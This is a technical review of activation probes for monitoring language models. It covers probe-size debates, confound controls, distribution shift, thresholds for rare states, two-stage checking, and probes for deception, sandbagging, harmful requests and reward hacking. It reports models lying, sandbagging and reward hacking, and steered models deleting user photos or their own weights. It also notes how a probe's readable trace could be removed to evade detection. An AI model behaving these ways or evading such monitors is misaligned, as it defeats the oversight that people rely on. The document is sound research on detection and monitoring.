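### The dispute over probe size

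Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes because an activation may preserve the entire input, and a flexible enough probe with enough data can then learn any task from it. When they compared their probes' mistakes, they found that the neural network probe often tagged singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, while the linear probe did so much less. They suggest that the neural network probe combined separate clues in a way that reveals little about ELMo.

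Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe instead, whatever its size. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between the label T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this definition, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes it.

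They applied this to BERT, an early transformer, and to fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the best on fastText left 0.39, so BERT provided 0.16 bits more, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory it cannot do worse, because its activations also identify the word. The negative results therefore reflect probes trained on limited data.

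Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also prove that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do. This undercuts their own measure, because a perfect probe would then measure a property of the language rather than of the model. Similarly, a model computes its activations from the transcript, so they can't contain more information about a deception label than the transcript does. They can make that information easier to extract, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

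They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves remembering facts about individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a different reason to doubt control tasks, which is that accuracy on them may not depend only on the probe. Its method obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it looked unselective, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite.

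Hewitt and Liang's own results support this objection. The same kind of linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on the control task at ELMo's first layer but 65.2% at its second. They suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

In a second paper, *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues no longer recommend choosing a probe by accuracy alone, and they point out that choosing by simplicity alone also fails. A one-hot vector has one coordinate per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for the rest. For part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes do better on these vectors than on BERT, because the word itself is usually the best clue. Relying on those probes alone would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that one-hot vectors contain more grammar than BERT.

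One proposal is to plot accuracy against complexity and keep every probe that no other probe beats on both. Suppose three probes have accuracies of 90%, 88% and 95% at complexities of 5, 20 and 50. The second is dropped because the first is both simpler and more accurate. The other two are kept because the third is more accurate than the first but also more complex. Complexity can be measured by the rank of the weight matrix, the size of the weights, or the probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels. These measures may rank probes differently, and the area under the resulting curve depends on the range of complexities included.

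Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and complexity in one number. They imagine that Alice knows the activations and labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Alice must also pay for the probe, either by describing its weights or by using an online code:

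1. Send the first block of labels without a probe.
2. Let Alice and Bob each fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block, and repeat.

Of 200 yes-or-no labels, the first 20 take 20 bits to encode. Suppose the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.7 on the next 20 examples, 0.8 on the next 40 and 0.9 on the last 120. These blocks take 10.3, 12.9 and 18.2 bits, for a total of 61.4 bits, whereas all 200 labels would need 200 bits without the probe. Probes that learn from few labels get short codes, so this measure is useful when labels are scarce.

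Voita and Titov tested it on ELMo with a large neural-network probe and the real and random tags from Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags have a code more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags still have a much shorter code. Code lengths also change little across ten probe sizes and depths, while accuracy comparisons depend on these settings.

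In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues reply that a code for the weights depends on a prior distribution, which a researcher could choose to favour a particular probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but it depends on the training algorithm and the block sizes. Neither approach rules out confounds, because a probe that measures length could also be simple, accurate and quick to learn.

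### When a small probe fails

A small probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. In the equality example, every linear probe is at chance although the two coordinates determine the label exactly. Hewitt and Liang found a smaller gap when they used probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. Even with settings chosen for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by products of their coordinates.

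A restricted probe may also miss a state because it reads the wrong layer or tokens, because it has too few labels, or, as Lee and Kondor warn, because of an unlucky choice of coordinates. Before reporting that a state is absent, researchers should add an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and check that the same procedure finds it. If it does, a null result on the original activations rules out signals of the same form that are at least as strong.

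### Untrained models, text classifiers and word embeddings

Another group of controls keeps the labels but replaces the activations.

| Replacement | What remains available to the probe | If it scores as well as the real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a randomly initialised model | The input words, mixed by untrained layers | Training has not made the label easier for this probe to read |
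| Text features, such as length and character sequences | The surface of the text | The probe may be reading surface features |
| Averaged word embeddings | The words and their usual associations, without order or context | Word associations are enough to predict the label |

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech was nearly as accurate on the untrained network (96.3%) as on the trained layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 versus 31.4). This suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when the network was untrained.

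A strong text-only score is not always a problem. If a conversation is high-stakes because it describes a failing dam, a text classifier should do well from the words alone. Subtracting its score from the probe's would remove part of the signal the probe is meant to detect, along with the confounds. But if the text classifier matches the probe on new data, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the text, and a monitor could use the text classifier instead.

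### *World Properties without World Models*

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the word-embedding control to four published results from three studies. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2 models. Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction in 25 open models that separated descriptions of pain from other sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotions of characters in short stories.

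Barenholtz kept the original linear methods but replaced the activations with averaged word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. These vectors reflect which words tend to occur together. A stronger baseline for places and people used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes places with the same name. The table gives R², the share of variance a ridge probe explains, on held-out items that have an article vector.

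| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude | Year of death | Median error for places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

GloVe recovers 54–66% of Llama's R², and the article vectors recover 88–98%. Predicting the average position of each place's country already gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a high R² does not require a detailed map. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average.

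However, R² understates the gap between the article vectors and the language models. Pythia's activations explain about as much variance in the coordinates as the article vectors do, but with half the median error. Each article vector is also already matched to the correct place, while a language model has to identify the place from its name.

For pain, averaged word vectors had an AUROC of 0.85–0.88 on held-out sentences, compared with 0.91–1.00 for the language models and 0.73 for a keyword baseline. The language models' scores are from the best of many layers, which favours them slightly. But word vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separated the two.

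The emotion test used 709 stories from an independent replication because the originals are not public. The story prompt prohibited naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. Word vectors still distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84–0.88. Directions built from the vectors of the emotion words, without any training stories, reached 0.75–0.80. Barenholtz gives no language-model score on the same stories, so it is unknown how much of the original signal word vectors recover.

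Barenholtz's results show that decoding alone is not enough to establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, since much of the decoding also works with fixed word associations. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack such a model. The language models' remaining advantage could come from richer associations or from something else.

### *Excess Separability*

Braun tried to subtract the confounds directly when detecting benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A probe compares suspect texts with reference texts that the model has supposedly not seen, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style. WikiMIA, a common test set for this problem, separates Wikipedia texts by date. A classifier using nuisance features, such as word embeddings, character sequences and length, told WikiMIA's two halves apart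 with a balanced accuracy of about 0.855.

The obvious correction is

excess at layer l = probe accuracy at layer l − accuracy of the nuisance classifier.

In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest excess gave a false alarm in 3% of runs with 96 nuisance features and 98.8% of runs with 1,200. With more features and the same number of texts, the nuisance classifier fitted more noise and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the probe look better by comparison.

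Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes with depth, using layer weights that add up to zero. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, accuracies of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 give a contrast of 0.10, whatever constant is subtracted from all three. But differences in topic or style can also become easier to read in later layers. To estimate this effect, Braun splits the reference texts into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference texts do. The model has supposedly seen neither group, so their depth profile provides a baseline:

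T = Σ (weight of layer l) × (probe accuracy at layer l − baseline accuracy at layer l).

Four comparisons between training and held-out texts from the same corpus showed no contamination signal in small Pythia models. Braun drew no conclusion about WikiMIA because the text itself differed too much between its two sets.

A stricter test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added randomly chosen questions from the PIQA benchmark to its training data, 7 or 50 times each. Random assignment removed nearly all the surface differences, and the nuisance classifier scored only 0.508–0.515. One of four comparisons initially gave p = 0.0075, but it involved the questions added 7 times, for which the signal should be weaker than for those added 50 times.

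The baseline was noisy, with a standard deviation across random splits 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label scores. After Braun included this uncertainty, p rose to 0.0745, so no contamination signal remained in any comparison that met the method's requirements. The method can miss weak signals, though. In simulations, accuracy had to rise by about one to two points between the embedding layer and the peak for the method to find a planted signal 80% of the time.

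### Removing or adding the probe's direction

Testing the third claim, that the model uses the representation, requires an intervention. Researchers can subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights w while the model runs. Boxo and colleagues did the same subtraction on stored activations. Researchers can also add a multiple of w to each activation, h → h + αw, where α sets the strength. They then check whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after equally large changes along random directions. Barenholtz notes that the emotion and pain studies both report behavioural effects, which word embeddings cannot reproduce. Adding the pain direction made models express worthlessness and failure, and some steered models chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights.

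Such results show that a direction can affect behaviour, but the effect may come from a related state. Tagliabue and colleagues found that a pain direction built by comparison with neutral sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction for negative emotion. Adding 10 units of the pain direction therefore also moves the activation 7.7 units along the negative emotion direction, which could be enough to change the behaviour. Random directions do not control for this, so researchers should also test directions for similar states at the same strength.

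The direction may also work by making certain words more likely. The pain direction promotes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless", so statements of worthlessness are weak evidence that the model uses a representation of pain. The model's choice to delete files is harder to explain this way. A large α may also move the activations outside their usual range, and the response may then reveal little about how the model normally works.

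Removing the probe's direction from the activations tests more directly whether the model normally uses it, but the direction that best predicts a state may differ from the one later layers read. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the state and n is unrelated noise. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly by subtracting the noise. Removing its direction changes both coordinates to n + s/2. The probe's score is then always zero, but a later layer that reads the first coordinate still receives half of the state's contribution.

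The model may therefore still use the state even if removing the direction doesn't change its behaviour, especially since other directions may carry the same information. Braun points out that this also makes it easy for a developer to evade detection by deleting the linearly readable trace of contamination while leaving the model's behaviour largely intact.

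## Using the probe on new data and for rare states

A monitor scores unlabelled conversations, which often come from sources unlike the training data. This distribution shift can make a near-perfect probe useless. When the state is rare, even a probe that still ranks examples well can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Why a held-out score can fall

Fitting a probe gives weight to any direction that separates the training classes, even if it is unrelated to the state. Suppose coordinate a reflects the state, and averages +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. Coordinate c reflects a confound, such as a phrase that appears in every deceptive prompt. In the training data, c has the same two averages, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Given plenty of data, logistic regression then weights c four times as heavily as a,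 so the score is a + 4c.

| Test data | AUROC of a + 4c | AUROC of a alone |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training source | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| New source, where a coin toss decides whether c averages +1 or −1 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| New source, where the confound goes with the opposite label | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Cross-validation on the training source would choose a + 4c every time, because the held-out folds contain the same confound. Splitting by scenario doesn't help if every scenario contains the confound. The controls described earlier cover only the confounds a researcher has thought of, but a test on a separate source can reveal others.

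A shift can also move all the scores by the same amount. If every score falls by 3, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold of zero now misses every positive example that used to score between 0 and 3.

Some changes have little effect on probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the batch size and numerical precision at which models run, and fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts changed. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes trained on English tasks to detect whether an agent has read instructions planted in its tool results transferred well to a Chinese version of the same tasks. *Legible Failures* (2026) found that a fixed probe for a narrow kind of error still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interfering material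 changed.

Other changes that look modest reduce a probe's performance much more. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a probe trained on MATH (competition problems) had an AUROC of only 0.630 on GSM8K (school-level word problems), although the language model was the same. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.753.

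### Choosing components that transfer

When a deception probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the relevant information, or the probe may have learned the wrong directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four datasets from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones.

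| Dataset | What the model does | Deceptive / honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying (training) | Answers a question in a simple scenario that gives it a reason to lie | 172 / 59 |
| Insider Trading Report | Acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information | 61 / 194 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | Has hidden its insider trading and now faces a direct question about it | 84 / 38 |
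| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks | 246 / 375 |

They averaged the layer-15 activations over each response, standardised them with the averages and spreads of the roleplay data, and used PCA to find the first 100 components of that data. All the probes were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty.

A probe trained on all the coordinates of the roleplay activations reached an AUROC of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then trained probes on each target dataset using only the 100 roleplay components. In five-fold cross-validation, these probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The 100 components therefore contained enough information to detect all three kinds of deception, but the roleplay probe had weighted them badly.

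The next step was to look for a smaller set of components on which a roleplay-trained probe would transfer. The search started with no components and repeated three operations:

1. Try adding each remaining component, and refit the probe on the roleplay data.
2. Score each version on labelled examples from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most, and stop when no component adds more than 0.001.

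Yoo and Skapars ran this search on four-fifths of the target data and tested the resulting probe on the rest. On average, the search kept 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table shows the two targets where the original probe had the most room for improvement.

| Training data | Features | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | All coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
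| Roleplay | 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Roleplay | Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target | All 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search has little practical use, because someone with labels from the target could train on them directly and do slightly better. Although the weights come from roleplay, the choice of components can carry a lot of information about the target labels, because there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 components out of 100. Yoo and Skapars therefore treat these scores as an upper bound on transfer.

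Two simple rules that use no target labels did not find the useful components. Keeping the components with the most variance worked only on Confirm, where transfer was already good. Keeping those with the largest weights in the roleplay probe did about as well as using all the coordinates. A third rule used the target labels to rank components by their weights in a target-trained probe, but the probe refitted on roleplay data scored below chance on Sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets and still cause the probe to misclassify examples if deception raises it in one dataset and lowers it in the other.

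Many of the useful components had low variance. None of the seven components the search chose from the full Confirm dataset was among the first 27, and only three of the 13 it chose for Report were among the first 20. Kumar found that 20 components were enough for a deception probe tested on data like its training data, but keeping only the first 20 here would discard most of the components that transfer.

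Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components by their meaning. They gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring roleplay examples for each component. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with providing details. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

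Without using any target data, this method closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided search on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. Confirm left too little room for improvement to compare methods. So the useful components could be only partly identified without target labels, and the evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training set. Earlier work had picked that layer for its performance across datasets, so the choice was not blind.

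The three targets also may not share a single transferable subspace. The components chosen for Report and Confirm don't overlap, although both datasets involve the same insider-trading scenario. Only five components were chosen for more than one target. Some of this lack of overlap may come from instability in the search, which can pick either of two components that work almost equally well.

### When the dataset gives away the label

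The worst failures occur when each class in the training data comes from its own source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. They took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last layer's activation at the last token.

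Across seven models, these probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same two sources. Wang and colleagues then applied them to other collections of prompts, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench).

| Malicious training data | Dolly, correctly passed | HarmBench, correctly flagged | AdvBench, correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
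| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each new collection contains only one class, so these error rates at a fixed threshold don't determine how well the probes ranked the prompts. For the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, the Dolly and HarmBench results are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90. But a badly placed threshold probably doesn't explain all the errors, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

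Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84–100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training sources. They then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their form, the probes passed 83–100% of them. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

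When asked directly whether each prompt was harmful, three of the language models classified 96.5–100% of the prompts correctly, including those in Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench. So they could compute whether a request was harmful, but the probes read activations from a run without the question, and those activations may not have contained that information.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are too narrow to support their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They based it on the finding that logistic regression, a small neural network and probes at other layers failed in much the same way. But in the training data, every Alpaca prompt was harmless and every prompt from the other source was malicious, so the style of the source predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in training favored harmfulness over style. The probe for high-stakes interactions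 described below was trained on pairs in which the same generator wrote both classes, and it transferred much better.

### What broke simple probes on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a different set of shifts, which Google DeepMind faced when it built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training prompts were short, but the test data included multi-turn conversations that gradually become malicious, and long prompts with a harmful request placed before, after or within a large body of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

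The table gives percentage error rates for some of the classifiers. The last column is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
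| Linear, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Design found by automated search | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.5 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

Mean pooling fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the attack. If 100 attack tokens each score 5 and a million other tokens each score −1, the average is −0.9994. Attention only partly solves this. Even if each attack token gets 100 times the weight of any other token, all 100 together get about 1% of the total weight. In these results, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, although the study describes its problem as too many false alarms on long texts.

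By contrast, taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 63% of the time at a million. The first two rows of the table show both problems in the same linear probe. The researchers trained it with mean pooling and changed only how they combined the token scores when using it.

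The two designs that worked best without training on long prompts limit both errors. One uses the highest ten-token average described earlier, so a single odd token matters less but a short attack still stands out. The other came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the one it produced closed roughly half the gap in test error between an ordinary attention probe and the best achievable probe. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

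No design was best on every shift. The running average missed the fewest multi-turn attacks in the table, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Apart from the linear ones, the better probes have many more parameters because they pass each activation through a neural network before pooling. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. This selection reduced the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best design's typical error was 3.9 points below that of the mean-pooled linear probe. The mean-pooled linear probe's main failure on long prompts comes from averaging, so better pooling may recover much of the difference without the extra network, but the study doesn't separate the effects of pooling and the network for its best designs.

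### Thresholds and rare states

A monitor needs a threshold, and a probe with a good AUROC may not have a useful one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, illustrates this clearly with probes for detecting any interaction in which the model's output could cause serious harm, such as a request for urgent medical advice.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with varied topics, tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed messages that relied too heavily on telltale words such as "emergency" or "minor". They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, social media posts about mental health and conversations involving tools. GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, and on a sample its labels agreed with human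 annotators 87% of the time, compared with 78% agreement between the annotators.

The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these datasets. A classifier based on word counts did far worse, so the probe had learned more than the vocabulary of the training messages. Some of its mistakes still depended on single words. For example, it classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

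With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes interactions, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model monitor detected 55%. Low detection at such a strict threshold is normal for an AUROC of 0.916. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC corresponds to about 35% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Detecting 90% would require an AUROC of about 0.995.

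How useful 43% is depends on how common the state is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 interactions are high-stakes. The probe then catches 43 of them and raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900, so its precision is

43 / (43 + 999) ≈ 4%.

In general, if a share π of interactions is positive,

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

On a test set with equal numbers of each class, the same probe at the same threshold has a precision of about 98%. All six test sets in the study were balanced this way. The researchers had also removed examples with moderate stakes, which are harder to classify and would appear in real traffic.

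If one example in 1,000 is high-stakes, a probe that detects 43% of them needs a false-positive rate of 0.043% for half of its alarms to be correct. At that rate, 23,000 low-stakes examples would produce only about ten false alarms, so confirming it takes a lot of data. The largest test set in the study had 2,984 examples, about 1,492 of them low-stakes, so even the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depended on the 15 or so highest-scoring low-stakes examples.

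If the state is rare, setting a threshold for new data doesn't require labels. Almost all the new data is negative, so flagging the top 1% of recent scores gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. This also corrects for a shift that moves every score by the same amount. Measuring what share of the positives the probe catches still requires labelled positive examples from the new data.

### Recalibration and a few new labels

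A probability from a balanced dataset is far too high for a rare state. If a share π₀ of the calibration data was positive and a share π of the new data is, the correction multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a probe calibrated on balanced data gives a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. If only one in 1,000 new examples is positive, correcting for this base rate changes the odds to 19 to 999, or a probability of 1.9%. The correction assumes that the scores within each class have the same distribution in the new data as in the calibration data, which a distribution shift can easily violate.

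The high-stakes probes had this second problem too. They mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's ratings, and by different amounts on different datasets. Refitting the two calibration coefficients on labelled examples from one dataset can correct the probabilities there, but may make them worse on another. Refitting also leaves the ranking of examples unchanged, so the detection rate at 1% false positives would remain 43%.

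Improving the ranking requires further training. McKenzie and colleagues report that training on 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and training on 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model's score. Even with 256 examples, starting from the probe trained on synthetic messages worked better than training on the new examples alone.

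Half of those new examples were high-stakes. If one interaction in 1,000 is positive, finding 16 positives by labelling random interactions would take about 16,000 labels. Labelling only the interactions the probe flags would take about 390 labels at 4% precision, but would find only the kinds of positives the probe already detects. Some labelled examples therefore have to come from below the probe's threshold or be deliberately constructed.

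### Two-stage checking

A probe that raises too many false alarms to act on alone can still select interactions for a second classifier that uses more compute. In the example above, the probe flags 1,042 of the 100,000 interactions, so the second classifier runs on about 1% of the traffic. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 39 true and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 4% to 44%.

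The second stage cannot recover the 57 interactions that the probe missed. Lowering the probe's threshold would reduce the number missed but send more interactions to the second stage. The high-stakes study suggests that false-positive rates of 20–40% could be acceptable for a first filter. The gain also depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If both are triggered by the word "emergency", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

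*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested a system that has a language model recheck the interactions whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. Consulting a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the interactions was as accurate as consulting it on all of them. The probe added almost no compute, since it uses about a millionth as much as a comparable language model monitor.

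The median score is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases in balanced data. But when one interaction in 1,000 is positive, the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless interaction, and the uncertain cases are near the top of the ranking. The researchers say they would not recommend their rule for deployment.

Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds instead. It uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a prompted Gemini model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a system that passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that such a pairing can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The evidence is stronger for the lower cost than for the gain in accuracy, because the confidence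 intervals of most of the settings they compared overlap. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

A model or user under pressure to avoid detection may weaken a probe, which is another reason not to rely on one alone.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a task's measure of success without doing what the designer intended, such as copying an answer key. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a probe for it that closely follows the compress-and-fit recipe. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. At each monitored layer, they converted the activations to sparse autoencoder features, standardised them, applied PCA and fitted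 a logistic regression. They then averaged the probabilities over tokens and layers to get the final score.

To test the probe on models it had not been fitted to, they fine-tuned further versions on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, though less steadily for Qwen than for Llama and Falcon. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the probe's F1 on these versions ranged from 0.760 to 0.946.

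The training label recorded which fine-tuned version produced an activation, not whether the answer was a hack. The probe may therefore partly detect traces of the fine-tuning, and those traces would also grow with the share of reward-hacking examples. F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. If 80% of a version's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

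Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes broader claims about more capable models working as agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a remembered solution, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. This broad definition may explain part of the high rate, since a model can reason about hidden tests and still solve the task honestly.

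Goodfire found an internal direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for passages that activate it strongly, and found some about computers built to do well only on speed tests and one about a neural network that hid information to cheat at its task. This makes it less likely that the direction reflects only a quirk of the synthetic code. But these passages only describe cheating, so the direction may respond to the topic as well as to the behaviour. An agent that mentions a loophole in order to avoid it could then receive a high score.

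Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacks missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. Even in the least affected of its tests, half of all runs contained a hack. At that rate, false alarms are a much smaller problem than they are for rare states. If a probe had the same 43% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate as the high-stakes probe, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If further training reduced reward hacking to one run in 1,000, only about 4% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.
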